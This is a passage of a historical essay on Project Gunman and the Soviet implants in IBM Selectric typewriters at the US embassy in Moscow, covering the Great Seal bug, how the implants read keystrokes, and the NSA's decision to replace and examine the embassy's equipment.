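# Project Gunman and the Bugged Moscow Embassy as Precedents for Distrusting All Equipment

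## The bugged embassy in Moscow and the idea of trusting no equipment

In the spring of 1984 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own, shipped roughly eleven tons of equipment home from the American embassy in Moscow. That summer its technicians found Soviet electronics hidden inside some of the typewriters. The earliest of these bugged machines had gone to Moscow in 1976. Each held an *implant*, a hidden device or change added to equipment so that it serves an adversary while still working normally. Meanwhile, Soviet workers constructing a new embassy office building nearby were putting listening devices into its structure. The United States halted construction in 1985 and did not open the building until 2000. In both cases American officials had to decide what to do with equipment or a building that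 they could not show to be free of bugs.

The State Department ran the embassy and was responsible for its security. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence abroad, had its own specialists in hidden devices and tampering. Their opponent was the KGB, the Soviet state security service, which spied abroad and watched foreigners in the Soviet Union. The American agencies did not get along. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's history of the typewriter affair, the NSA's director was reluctant to take his plan to the State Department because the NSA had spent several years writing critical reports about security in the department's buildings. He also expected the CIA to mishandle the plan.

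The embassy did its sensitive work in its *chancery*, or office building, an old apartment house that American diplomats had occupied since 1953. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes it as cramped, unsafe and thoroughly open to Soviet espionage. Its halls were 36 inches wide. The Soviets supplied the water, heat and electricity, and sometimes cut them off. They also supplied many of the staff. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) records 1985 testimony by a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) expert that more than 200 Soviet nationals held support jobs there. The two governments agreed in 1969 to exchange sites for new embassies in each other's capitals, but they haggled over the terms for years, and building in Moscow began only in 1979.

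### The Great Seal bug

American officials had long expected the Soviets to use microphones to eavesdrop on them in Moscow. The State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011) quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who recalled that he and his colleagues had taught themselves to assume that most walls there "had ears". The most famous listening device was inside a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Soviet schoolchildren had given the carving to the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, and it hung for years in Spaso House, the ambassador's residence.

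The carving held a small metal cavity closed by a very thin membrane, with an antenna attached. The device had no battery or wires. Soviet operators aimed a strong radio signal at it from outside the house. Speech in the room moved the membrane, which altered the signal the device sent back, and a receiver turned those changes back into sound. The device emitted nothing when the operators' signal was off, and several searches of the house failed to find it.

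Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, suspected that the Soviets knew about these searches in advance. In September 1952 he posed as a house guest for three days and had his equipment sent separately. Kennan, by then ambassador, dictated from an old unclassified dispatch while Bezjian searched for a radio signal carrying Kennan's voice and traced it to the carving. President Truman then ordered work on equipment to detect such devices. The government kept quiet about the find until 1960, when its ambassador to the United Nations displayed a carving in the Security Council to answer Soviet complaints about American spy flights.

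Sources differ on when the gift was presented and when the bug was discovered, though the differences don't affect the later story. Maneki and the NSA's museum date the gift to 4 August 1945, while Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to 1946. Reuvers and Simons (2015) note in *The Great Seal Bug* that other accounts give July 1945 or even February of that year, during the Yalta conference. The State Department dates the discovery to 12 September 1952. Reuvers and Simons prefer 10 September, which is better supported because an internal FBI memorandum of 11 September already mentions the device. Estimates of how long the Soviets listened therefore range from six to seven years.

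In the 1980s, the embassy still thought of bugging mainly as a threat to speech, so it focused on protecting conversations. George Shultz, later secretary of state, remembered being told before a visit in 1973 that the only secure place to talk in Moscow was a boxlike room in the middle of the embassy, surrounded by electronic measures. But even if diplomats talked only in that room, a secretary could type up the results on an ordinary office typewriter outside it.

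A typewriter is a *plaintext device*, a machine that handles text before anyone encrypts it. Maneki writes that until 1984 the United States believed the Soviets had used only microphones and similar listening devices against the embassy. Not everyone can have believed this, because a technician X-rayed parts of some typewriters in 1978 but missed the implants. But even in 1984, many of the NSA staff who searched the equipment expected to find an implant in the encryption machines.

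### The sequence of events

The typewriter dates below come from Maneki, and the building dates come from the Senate committee, the State Department and Air & Space Forces Magazine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1976 | The first typewriter known to have held an implant goes to Moscow |
| September 1979 | Construction of the new chancery begins |
| 1982 | American intelligence agencies have signs of bugging in the new structure |
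| August 1983 | The NSA learns that an allied government has found a Soviet implant in its own embassy |
| February 1984 | President Reagan approves Project GUNMAN, the NSA's plan to replace and examine the Moscow embassy's equipment |
| May 1984 | The replacement equipment leaves for Moscow |
| 23 July 1984 | An NSA technician finds the first typewriter implant |
| 25 March 1985 | CBS television makes the typewriter implants public |
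| 17 August 1985 | The State Department halts work on the new chancery and locks out the Soviet workers |
| May 2000 | The new embassy building opens |

Maneki does not name the ally that warned the NSA in August 1983. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher and spy equipment, identifies it as France and the affected machine as a teleprinter. The Soviet operation continued after the warning. By Maneki's figures, four of the thirteen bugged typewriters found in the Moscow embassy arrived in January 1984, five months after the warning and a month before Reagan signed. Three more were found in the American consulate in Leningrad, for a total of sixteen.

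The first public account, CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985), was less precise. Correspondent David Martin reported that about a dozen typewriters had been in use since 1982, but added that experts now suspected an earlier version of the same operation.

The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, which it put in the most sensitive offices. Investigators concluded that Soviet intelligence officers had most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the machines on their way to the embassy. Simplified accounts say instead that the NSA replaced every typewriter and that the implants were installed at the factory.

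That second conclusion is inferred from opportunity. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit an implant in half an hour, and according to the State Department's history, the typewriters had probably travelled without a courier. Nobody has produced a witness or document showing that it happened.

### Total equipment distrust

When the NSA began planning in the second half of 1983, it had no evidence against any particular machine in the American embassy. It had one implant, from the embassy of a Western ally. Its analysts reasoned that only a large, modern industry could have made such advanced components, and that nobody would build such an industry for a single device. They also reasoned that if the KGB would go to these lengths against an ally, it would surely do as much against the United States. The implant was hard to detect by the usual methods, and even someone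 who took the host machine apart would probably miss it without the best training. So the agency planned to remove, replace and examine all the embassy's telecommunications and information-processing equipment, whether or not anything seemed wrong with it.

*Total equipment distrust* means treating every item in a place as compromised until there is positive reason to trust it, instead of suspecting only items with signs of tampering. This shifts the burden of proof from rejecting a machine, which would otherwise require evidence such as a strange signal or a part that does not belong, to accepting it. An inspection that finds nothing odd is weak evidence for accepting a machine when the adversary is known to hide things well.

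Suppose the owner of a large house learns that a former lodger copied some of the keys, but not which ones. Checking the locks for scratches or stiffness won't help, because copying a key leaves no mark on its lock. Under a policy of total distrust, he would replace every lock, including those that work perfectly, and buy the new ones from a locksmith the lodger never dealt with.

Total equipment distrust goes further than "zero trust", a style of computer network design, though the two are easy to confuse. A zero-trust network gives users no access merely for being inside it. It checks who is asking, and from what device, each time somebody requests a file or a service. This is a real protection, but it relies on the computers that make the checks and the chips that hold the keys. Total equipment distrust extends to that hardware too. Checking requests would not have protected text typed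 on the Moscow typewriters, because the bugs captured it as the secretary typed.

The Senate committee applied the same reasoning in 1987. A Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, had admitted helping the KGB, and investigators were looking into claims that guards had let Soviet agents into the chancery. The committee wrote that, in the worst case, the agents had spent hours at a time in the most sensitive areas, so the government had to presume that all the embassy's communications equipment and documents were compromised. The committee based this presumption solely on the agents' access, which at the time was only alleged.

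*The Art of High-Tech Snooping* (1987), a press article from April of that year, reported that technicians had searched the Moscow embassy for weeks and found not so much as a wire. It called this "chilling" rather than reassuring, because American experts were virtually certain that the bugs were there and too well hidden to find. The experts may have been right, but if finding a bug and finding none both confirm the suspicion, no search can ever end the distrust. The definition avoids this problem with the words "until there is positive reason to trust it", but only if it is accompanied by some account of what would count as a reason. For example, it might be enough that the item came from a supplier the adversary is believed not to have reached and that someone reliable has had charge of it ever since.

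### What the record rests on

Most of what is publicly known about the typewriters comes from Maneki, who was a senior historian at the NSA. The technical findings in her account deserve more confidence than the anecdotes. For the number of implants, their design and their shipping dates, she cites technical reports that NSA analysts wrote between the summer of 1984 and January 1985, when they had the implants to examine. For the anecdotes (the night of the discovery, the hauling of machines up and down the embassy stairs, the rivalry over credit), she relies largely on interviews that NSA historians recorded between 1996 and 2009, some of them more than twenty years after the events.

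It is also an agency's history of its own success, and it portrays the State Department unfavorably. But the department's own historians agree with her on an important point. They describe "serious flaws" in how the typewriters had reached Moscow, quoting an official panel from 1985.

Much remains secret. An earlier release of the same history, NSA's *Learning from the Enemy*, still carries its Top Secret markings, and censors blacked out names, most of the passage on the ally's implant and several of the measures against tampering. The later public edition restores some of this and replaces the rest with general wording. For instance, NSA staff prepared the replacement equipment in four trailers. The work done in the third is blacked out in the earlier release and described only as "special procedures" in the public edition.

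The fullest early source on the new building is the Senate committee, which held closed hearings and sent staff to inspect the site. It called the bugging massive and sophisticated but kept the details classified. Memoirs such as Kennan's and Shultz's add the recollections of senior officials, which may be selective. Nearly all of this material is American, so accounts of Soviet intentions are mostly American deductions.

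Nobody knows which documents the Soviets read through the bugged typewriters, and probably nobody ever will. The NSA worked out in detail what an implant was able to read. The FBI tried to find out when each typewriter had reached its post, which office it had stood in and who had used it, but failed because the embassy and the consulate routinely destroyed their records every two years and the staff who might have remembered had moved on.

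## How the typewriter implant read and sent what was typed

All sixteen implants were inside IBM Selectrics, electric typewriters that print from a single ball. Older typewriters had a separate metal arm for each letter. The Selectric's ball is a little over an inch across, with all its characters raised on the surface. When a typist presses a key, the machine tilts and turns the ball until the right character faces the paper, then strikes it against the ribbon. Levers and springs position the ball mechanically, but the levers work in binary, so anyone who could follow the movements of six small parts could tell which key the typist had pressed.

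### From a keypress to a binary code

Twelve of the sixteen machines were Selectric IIs. This model's type ball carries 88 characters in four rows of 22. Half of each row faces the paper in ordinary typing, and the other half, on the far side of the ball, holds the capitals. When the shift key isn't pressed, the machine can therefore type 44 characters, eleven from each row. IBM's *Selectric Instruction Manual* (1966), a guide for repair engineers to the first Selectric, explains how the machine selects one.

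Each character key sits above a flat metal bar with lugs along its lower edge. Pressing the key pushes the bar down in front of a turning shaft, which drives the bar forward. Each lug then pushes one of six rods, and each rod pushes a small sliding arm at the left of the keyboard. Because no two bars have the same set of lugs, each key moves a different combination of the six arms. IBM calls these arms "latch interposers", while the NSA's history mostly calls them "bails".

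The arms control levers that add up fixed amounts of movement. For example, the link that tilts the ball joins a short lever a third of the way along. If the machine pulls down the end farther from the link, the link moves a third as far as that end and the ball tilts by one row. If it pulls down the nearer end, the link moves two thirds as far and the ball tilts by two rows. Pulling down both ends tilts the ball by three rows. A similar set of levers turns the ball.

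When an arm slides forward, it unhooks its part of the lever system, so five of the six arms leave their contribution out of the sum when they move. The labels below come from Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*.

| Arm | Effect if the arm stays back | Effect if the arm slides forward |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Ball tilts one row | None |
| T2 | Ball tilts two rows | None |
| R1 | Ball turns one step | None |
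| R2 | Ball turns two steps | None |
| R2A | Ball turns two steps | None |
| R5 | None | Ball turns five steps the other way |

To print a character in the second row, three steps round from the middle, the ball has to tilt by one row and turn by three steps. For the tilt, T1 stays back and T2 slides forward. For the turn, R1 and R2A stay back (one step plus two) and R2 slides forward. R5 stays back. With 1 for an arm that moves and 0 for one that stays, in the order of the table, the code is 010100. Six arms allow 64 codes, more than enough for 44 characters.

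The keyboard also has a tube of loose steel balls that leaves room for only one bar to go down at a time, because two bars moving together would print the wrong character. This happened to help an eavesdropper, since the arms never mixed the codes of two keys.

The shift key gives the ball an extra half turn by pulling on a separate pulley, without using the six arms. The space bar, backspace, tab and carriage return also have their own mechanisms.

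### Magnets and a hollow bar

NSA staff worked out the design by taking apart a bugged typewriter and a clean one side by side, filming and photographing each part. According to Maneki, the Soviets had replaced the six original arms, which were made of metal that can be magnetized, with arms of nonmagnetic metal that each had a very strong magnet in the tip.

The tips pointed at a structural aluminum bar that runs across the machine below the keyboard. The Soviets had also replaced this bar with a hollow one that held the electronics. The NSA's X-ray of the bar shows six round spots along one edge. Crypto Museum identifies these as magnetometers, sensors that measure a magnetic field, each lined up with the tip of one arm. When an arm slid forward, its magnet moved and the field at its sensor changed. Because aluminum is not magnetic, the sensors could work through the wall of the bar.

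According to Crypto Museum, the Soviets also replaced the guide holding the tips in place with a nonmagnetic one. Steel parts would presumably have spread each magnet's field to its neighbors and blurred the readings. The type of magnetometer is unknown, though Crypto Museum thinks it was probably built from small coils. The new arms did the same mechanical job as the old ones, so the typewriter still typed normally.

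The implant registered a character only if at least one arm moved, and it could not register the hyphen. According to Crypto Museum, the hyphen is the only character for which none of the six arms moves. By the table above, the ball then tilts three rows and turns five steps. Maneki's explanation fits the mechanism less well. She says the ball does not move because the hyphen is at its home position, which cannot be right for the first Selectric, at least, because IBM gives "z" as the character at rest. Her source concerned the Selectric III, a later model with a different ball, which may account for the discrepancy.

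### Forty-four keys and sixteen codes

The public record is much less complete about what the implant did next with the six readings. Maneki writes that it compressed them into a "four-bit frequency select word" and could store eight four-bit characters in a buffer. When the buffer was full, a transmitter in the bar sent out its contents. Her source for these details is a 1991 NSA report on recovering text from Selectric IIIs. Only four of the sixteen machines were that model, and the implants in the others may have coded the text differently.

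Four bits have only 16 possible values, and giving each of 44 keys its own code takes six bits. If the implant stored each character in four bits, several keys must have shared a code, so the implant discarded some information before transmitting. Maneki confirms that the output left "some ambiguity" about which characters the typist had struck. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text.

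She does not record which keys shared a code, but Crypto Museum offers what it calls educated guesses. In its main proposal, each of the nine most common English letters had its own code, the other seventeen letters shared six codes, and punctuation shared the last one. Digits would also have had to share codes.

Crypto Museum also considers whether the implant spread each six-bit reading over more than one four-bit word. This is hard to reconcile with Maneki's description of eight four-bit characters, and it would have left much less ambiguity to resolve. The implant therefore probably grouped keys, but how it grouped them is a guess. The phrase "frequency select" is also unclear. Crypto Museum connects it with the frequency of letters, but an engineer could equally have used it for a word that selected a radio frequency.

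### A sentence as the Soviets may have received it

Suppose that Crypto Museum's guess is right and that the nine letters with their own codes were e, t, a, o, i, n, s, h and r, which make up about 70 percent of ordinary English text. Suppose also that the other letters shared codes in alphabetical order, so that 1 stands for b, c or d; 2 for f, g or j; 3 for k, l or m; 4 for p, q or u; 5 for v, w or x; and 6 for y or z. Let 7 stand for any punctuation mark. The alphabetical order is invented for this example. A secretary types a short instruction:

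| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| On the paper | Re-draft the cable to Geneva by Monday. |
| Characters the six arms reveal | redraftthecabletogenevabymonday. |
| After reduction to sixteen codes | re1ra2tthe1a13eto2ene5a163on1a67 |
| As sent, eight characters at a time | re1ra2tt, he1a13et, o2ene5a1, 63on1a67 |

The implant loses the capitalization, the spaces and the hyphen before compression. It records a capital letter as lower-case because both forms have the same position on their own half of the ball. Compression then makes twelve of the 31 letters ambiguous. Ten have three possible readings and the other two have two, so the string could stand for 236,196 different letter sequences.

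Hardly any of those sequences are English. The group "1a13e" has 27 readings, of which "cable" is the only common word. "Re1ra2t" has nine, and only "redraft" makes sense. Letter frequencies help even before a reader recognizes whole words. In Crypto Museum's example, c and u share a code, and where it occurs twice in a row, "cu" is a better guess than "uc" because it is more common in English. Someone could do this by hand or have a computer do part of it.

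A reader would need the rest of the sentence to tell some words apart. Under the same grouping, "make", "male", "lake", "lame" and "kale" all come out as "3a3e", and "but" looks the same as "cut". A designer could reduce such clashes by grouping each common letter with rare ones, which the alphabetical order does not do.

Numbers would probably have been harder to recover than words, because a wrong letter usually spoils a word, while a wrong digit in a date or a sum of money produces another plausible number. Unfamiliar names raise the same difficulty, though the KGB could have compared a partial name with lists of people it already knew about. The implant did not register the tab, carriage return or backspace, so columns of figures would have run together and backspacing to correct a mistake would have left stray letters in the recovered text.

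The implant sent text in *burst transmissions*, radio signals so short that they are hard to notice. At an assumed typing speed of five characters a second, the eight-character buffer would fill in 1.6 seconds. Spaces and hyphens take time to type but do not enter the buffer, so ordinary text fills it more slowly. The example has 39 characters, including spaces, and takes 7.8 seconds to type. The implant would have sent it in four bursts, about one every two seconds. If the typist stopped before the buffer was full, the letters already in it would presumably have stayed there until she started again.

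### Power and radio

Each implant transmitted at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz, close to the frequencies of television stations, which helped hide the signal. Some implants had a special screw that connected the electronics to the typewriter's metal linkage, which acted as an antenna. Crypto Museum points out that the heavy aluminum housing would have limited the range, so the receiver must have been very near the embassy or even near the room. Soviet operators could switch the implant on and off by remote control.

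Boing Boing's *Ingenious Cold War keylogger the Russians used to bug Selectric typewriters* (2019) describes the bursts as encrypted and hopping across multiple frequencies. Maneki mentions neither feature. The idea of hopping may come from the three frequency bands, or from the puzzling "frequency select word". Replacing 44 typewriter keys with sixteen codes would have made the signal harder for an outsider to read, but it is a form of compression and needs no secret key.

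The earliest implants ran on batteries. Maneki distinguishes three types, with eight, nine or ten cells. Later battery models had a test point under a screw at the end of the bar, where someone could insert a probe to check the voltage. This would have been useful before delivery, and also afterwards to anyone who could get at the typewriter, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Crypto Museum reports batteries dated 1976 and 1979. A 1979 battery in a machine delivered in 1977 would mean that somebody had opened the typewriter to change the battery, but it may equally have come from a machine delivered in 1982.

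Two other types ran on mains power instead of batteries, drawing it through the typewriter's on-off switch, which the Soviets had modified. According to Maneki, these types also had beacons that indicated whether the typewriter was on. She describes a transformer inside the switch. Crypto Museum mentions a transformer in one passage, but in another it identifies the part as a small, custom-made capacitor that supplied the implant with about 12 volts.

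### Sixteen machines in five generations

Maneki gives the dates on which the bugged typewriters went to the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. Crypto Museum lists how many went to Leningrad on each date.

| Date | Destination | Machines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
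| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains, more advanced |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Battery, more advanced |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains, more advanced |

The table leaves out Crypto Museum's version numbers because they imply two battery and three mains types, whereas Maneki and Crypto Museum's own text give three battery and two mains types.

The Soviets kept using batteries after they introduced mains power, and they continued to improve both kinds of machine. They sent a mains-powered one to Moscow in 1977 and a new battery-powered one to Leningrad in 1982.

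The list covers only the machines that American inspectors found in 1984 or soon afterwards, so it would omit any bugged typewriter the embassy had already discarded. The gap in Moscow between November 1977 and February 1982 may therefore be a real pause in the operation, or it may reflect machines that had left the building before the inspections.

Six of the thirteen Moscow implants were in the 44 typewriters that the NSA shipped home, and the other seven were in machines that had stayed behind. About one in twenty of the embassy's roughly 250 typewriters was bugged, compared with nearly one in seven of the 44. Since the NSA's replacements went to the most sensitive offices, the Soviets may have managed to direct bugged machines to where they would learn most, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

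NSA engineers estimated that installing an implant took half an hour, which is plausible because the difficult work was done beforehand. The Soviets had already designed the circuits and made a bar and arms that matched IBM's, so the installer only had to swap parts. A Selectric has some 2,800 parts, according to IBM, and the known changes involved about a dozen: the bar, the six arms, the guide and, depending on the version, a switch and a few small fittings. Crypto Museum estimates that the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, took less than an hour.

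### What the press supposed in 1985

After CBS Evening News broke the story, journalists tried to explain how the typewriter bugs worked. In June 1985 *Discover* magazine printed a bugging expert's theory. He reasoned that the Selectric's ball takes a different amount of time to reach each letter, so a microphone in the room could pick up the noise of typing and a computer could work out the letters from the intervals.

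An NSA engineer who helped take the implant apart thought this was a good idea but wrong. Maneki reports that he told the agency's historians, "The bug was not based on sound or timing." The hardware supports his account, since a hidden microphone would not have needed magnets in the arms or sensors to track them.

*Time* magazine had speculated in April that the Soviets gave each character its own electronic or magnetic signature. Maneki cites this as an example of the press failing to understand how sophisticated the implant was. That seems a little harsh, because nearly every character did produce its own pattern of magnetic changes, even though *Time* did not know about the arms or the binary code.

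According to the CBS report, antennas hidden in the embassy walls relayed the signals to a listening post. Crypto Museum considers this highly unlikely, partly because the Americans had inspected the building thoroughly. That argument is weak, since American inspections had also missed the typewriter implants for years. Crypto Museum suspects that an antenna discovered in an embassy chimney in 1978 relayed signals from the early battery-powered models. CBS may therefore have been right that the building contained a relay, even if it was not in the walls.

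### Why encryption did not help

Encryption protects a message only between the machine that encrypts it and the machine that decrypts it, and the implant read the text before it was encrypted. Even an unbreakable cipher would not have changed what the implant sent. Guarding the cipher machines would not have helped either, because the implant was in a typewriter, often in another room.

The implant could also capture text that never reached a cipher machine, such as early drafts, internal memoranda and letters that left the embassy by courier. Breaking the embassy's cipher would have revealed only its encrypted messages. Anyone who wants to protect a secret therefore has to trust every machine that handles it in readable form. According to Maneki, the Soviet government prohibited its own staff from using electric typewriters for classified information.

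## Replacing equipment before knowing what was bugged

When NSA officials decided to replace the Moscow embassy's equipment, the only implant they had was one from an ally's equipment. According to Maneki, they reasoned that the KGB had planted it, that an industry able to make such parts had probably made more, that some were probably in the American embassy because the United States was a more important target, and that a search on site would probably miss them and alert the KGB.

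Because the plan worked, it is easy to overrate the steps that led to it. The best supported is the ally's implant, which the NSA's own analysts examined. If the ally was France, it found more than one bugged device. Dobbs (1985), in *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*, relayed a French magazine's text of a message that the French embassy in Moscow had sent to Paris on 11 January 1983. The message reported bugs in all the embassy's teleprinters, which had arrived between October 1976 and February 1977. The first bugged American typewriter also went to Moscow in October 1976. The French Foreign Ministry would not comment, but The Cipher Brief's *Book Review*, on a later history of the affair, also treats the French discovery as the key lead. The NSA learned of its ally's implant only in August 1983, so the news apparently took seven months to reach it.

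The size of the Soviet electronics industry is weak evidence of a large number of implants, because the industry already existed to supply the armed forces, and a small workshop could have drawn on it for a handful of devices. The bugged teleprinters found throughout the ally's embassy are better evidence, if the NSA knew of them. The analysts were right to expect a large programme, but every implant found in the American embassy's equipment in Moscow was in a typewriter, and none was of the type the ally had found.

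The importance of the United States may have made it a likelier target than the ally, but that shows only how much the KGB wanted to get into the embassy. The NSA had its own evidence about whether the KGB could. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal NSA history, describes a team that the agency sent to inspect the embassy in 1982. The team found cipher locks "that didn't cipher" and alarms that made no sound, and the FBI confirmed the problems in its own survey. These findings arguably supported the plan more than the comparison with the ally did, since they showed that the embassy was easy to enter.

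Searching on site was unlikely to succeed in 1983 because nobody yet knew what to look for. It was also dangerous. Maneki writes that the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs in their embassies. Searching became more promising once the NSA had a typewriter implant to show people. The NSA trained staff from other agencies to inspect machines in the field, by eye and by X-ray. According to Maneki, these staff found the ten bugged typewriters still in Moscow and Leningrad, but Johnson says the NSA retrieved those machines.

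Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the NSA could list every machine that might hold an implant and get a clean substitute for each one. Nobody seems to have defended either assumption at the time, and both were false for the typewriters.

### The decision and who knew of it

Walter Deeley, the NSA's deputy director for communications security, led the planning with the head of a research division. The NSA first briefed Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, who said the matter should go to the president at once. An NSA liaison officer then took it to the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, wrote the memorandum of approval that Reagan signed in February 1984, about six months after the warning.

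Poindexter told the liaison officer to brief only Secretary of State Shultz and CIA director William Casey. The officer begged to add Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior official under Shultz, because he feared he couldn't reach Shultz if the NSA needed help with the State Department. Poindexter gave in. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987) lists Casey among the officials who persuaded Reagan to approve the plan, but by the liaison officer's account, Casey heard of it from the NSA only after Reagan had signed.

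Arthur Hartman, the ambassador in Moscow, learned of the project from a handwritten note that NSA staff delivered in person when they arrived, a sensible precaution in a building where any machine might be transmitting what people typed. Hartman announced an upgrade of the embassy's communications, and the staff were pleased to get new equipment without paying for it from their own budget. Johnson gives a different cover story, that the old equipment was going home for a workplace safety inspection. The two stories are compatible, since the upgrade explained the arrival of new machines and the inspection explained the removal of old ones.

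Keeping the plan secret from embassy staff created its own risks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the visiting team put a round-the-clock guard on the suspect equipment, and that a State Department communicator who did not know about the plan sent a message to Washington demanding an explanation. If he drafted it on a bugged typewriter, the KGB could have read it. Power shortages began soon afterwards, though the newspaper's source acknowledged that this "might have been a coincidence". Maneki reports that the Soviets cut the power to the embassy's elevator after the first day of deliveries and called it preventive maintenance.

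The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station*, a review by the historian Kristie Macrakis, says the KGB probably followed the operation, because it had bugged the equipment. The KGB could have noticed that several of its bugged typewriters stopped transmitting within days of one another. But the NSA detected no interference with its shipments in either direction, and seven bugged typewriters were still in the embassy when inspectors looked for them. Either the KGB did not understand what was happening or it could not get to the machines in time. The secrecy was therefore probably sufficient for the plan, even if it was incomplete.

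Johnson writes that the NSA got little cooperation from the State Department below Shultz and Eagleburger, and that Hartman was reluctant to accept the discovery. Deeley later said that "the bureaucracy was opposed to any operation in there".

### Ten tons in, eleven tons out

Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace the equipment. Counted from mid-February, the deadline would have fallen in late May, the month the shipment left for Moscow.

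The first obstacle was that the embassy had no central inventory, so nobody knew what needed replacing. The NSA could not send a team to count everything, because the KGB might notice. Instead it sent telecommunications staff, who quickly collected the information it needed to order replacements. A few trusted employees of the embassy's communications center also helped it obtain diagrams and blueprints. These often did not match the machines that suppliers had delivered, so a difference between a machine and its diagram might be a sign of tampering or of bad paperwork.

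Software made the job harder. The embassy used office computers made by Wang, an American company, and its departments had adapted the programs to their own needs. A new computer of the same model would not have done the same work, so the NSA had to keep track of each variation. It bought about 40 percent of the equipment and took the rest from its own stock and other sources. It found everything it needed except the typewriters.

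The replacements travelled under guard by way of Frankfurt. Johnson writes that all of them flew on to Moscow in two chartered airliners. Maneki says they went in stages, because the embassy had no room for ten tons of equipment at once. Maneki's earlier, classified text explains that a fire in 1978 had damaged the attic, and its floor might not hold the weight. The season helped conceal the deliveries, because large items could enter the embassy only by an outside hoist that was frozen all winter, and the Soviets were used to seeing big deliveries in the spring.

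The elevator was out of action, so the team carried most of the equipment by hand. They unpacked each new machine in the attic, took it down to its place and set it up. Others carried the old machine back up and packed it in the new one's box. They began with the State Department's communications center and worked through the rest of the building. The teletype machines were the hardest to move because they were very heavy and almost too wide for the stairs. One NSA employee spent ten days on this work and remembered it as a "glorious adventure".

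About ten tons of equipment went into the embassy and eleven came out. Some of Maneki's sources said that less equipment went in because the new models were upgrades, and others said that the extra weight was bags of sensitive trash that the NSA wanted to examine in the United States.

### Two hundred typewriters short

The NSA nearly left out the typewriters, which Johnson calls "an afterthought". The planners overlooked them in their first evaluation, although some handled classified text, and only a hurried count showed that the embassy had about 250. The official in charge of the swap told NSA historians that if the new typewriters had not arrived in time, "I would have shipped without them without a wink".

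If the NSA had left the typewriters in Moscow, it would have brought home tons of cipher machines, teletypes, computers and copiers, searched them for months and found nothing, because every implant was in a typewriter. Officials would have wrongly concluded either that the embassy was clean or that the bugs were too well hidden to find. A policy of distrusting all equipment covers only what is on the equipment list, and specialists in communications security had drawn up this one.

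The NSA had only 50 replacement typewriters, largely because Moscow's mains supply required 220-volt machines. European suppliers had none, and IBM's factory in Lexington, Kentucky, had nearly run out. The NSA could therefore swap machines only in the most sensitive offices. It brought 44 old ones home and left roughly 206 in use, including seven of the thirteen that were bugged.

Johnson says that the first shipment contained ten bugged typewriters. Maneki's count of six is more likely to be right, because she accounts for all sixteen by location. Inspectors found ten more later, so Johnson may have switched the two numbers.

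On Maneki's figures, the NSA did much better than chance. If the thirteen bugged machines in Moscow had been scattered at random among 250, a batch of 44 would have held two or three on average, and six or more only about one time in seventy. Johnson suggests that the KGB may have chosen which typewriters to bug by looking for Tempest modifications, which reduce the stray electrical signals from which an eavesdropper might reconstruct text. Typewriters meant for sensitive work often had these modifications, and anyone who opened the crates could recognize them.

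But the sensitivity of an office was an imperfect guide. Johnson writes that the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and its human rights officer had bugged typewriters, and the Wall Street Journal reports that there was one in Hartman's own office. Others were in less sensitive offices, and Johnson writes that the one in the agricultural attaché's office yielded some of the best information. The released text gives no evidence for that judgment, which is hard to reconcile with the FBI's failure to establish who had used which machine. It is still plausible, because embassy staff talk to each other and a memorandum about grain purchases may reveal a good deal about policy.

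The partial replacement protected the embassy poorly, because more than half of the bugged typewriters in Moscow stayed in place and the cover story gave the people using them no reason to be careful. It was much more successful as a way of finding out what the KGB had done. The six implants it recovered were more than enough to work out the design, which allowed inspectors to find the other ten. Someone with too few replacements might therefore choose which machines to replace partly for what the removed ones could reveal. In Moscow, replacing machines in sensitive offices helped with both protection and discovery, because the KGB also cared most about those offices. If an adversary hides its implants in neglected equipment, replacing only the most important machines could leave every implant in place and provide none to study.

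The embassy could also have protected its text without new typewriters. Johnson, citing a history by Michael Beschloss and Strobe Talbott, reports that Jack Matlock, the ambassador in the late 1980s, refused to use electric typewriters and wrote his drafts in longhand. An order to do the same in the spring of 1984 would have protected the offices that got no new machine, but it would also have revealed what the NSA suspected to everyone in the building, including any informers.

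The embassy's acceptance of the four bugged typewriters that reached Moscow in January 1984 is harder to excuse. Crypto Museum lists these four as Selectric IIIs with the newest version of the implant. Officials told CBS Evening News that without the ally's warning the bugs might still have been in place. Yet the embassy kept accepting typewriters that the KGB had been able to open on the way.

The NSA was still preparing a plan to replace everything and did not want to discuss it with the State Department, whose staff ordered and shipped the typewriters. Holding back one winter delivery, or sending it by courier, would have cost little and needed no presidential signature, but it would have required telling someone at the State Department that office equipment on its way to Moscow was at risk.

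## Keeping replacement equipment from being tampered with

American rules already required couriers to accompany any equipment meant for classified work, which should have kept the KGB away from the typewriters. But according to Johnson's internal NSA history, a small percentage of this equipment "escaped" and travelled as ordinary freight with office furniture. The KGB probably altered the typewriters while they waited for customs inspection, in Moscow or perhaps in Poland. Crypto Museum notes that the Americans had not used packaging that would reveal tampering, so a carefully repacked typewriter would have aroused no suspicion when it arrived.

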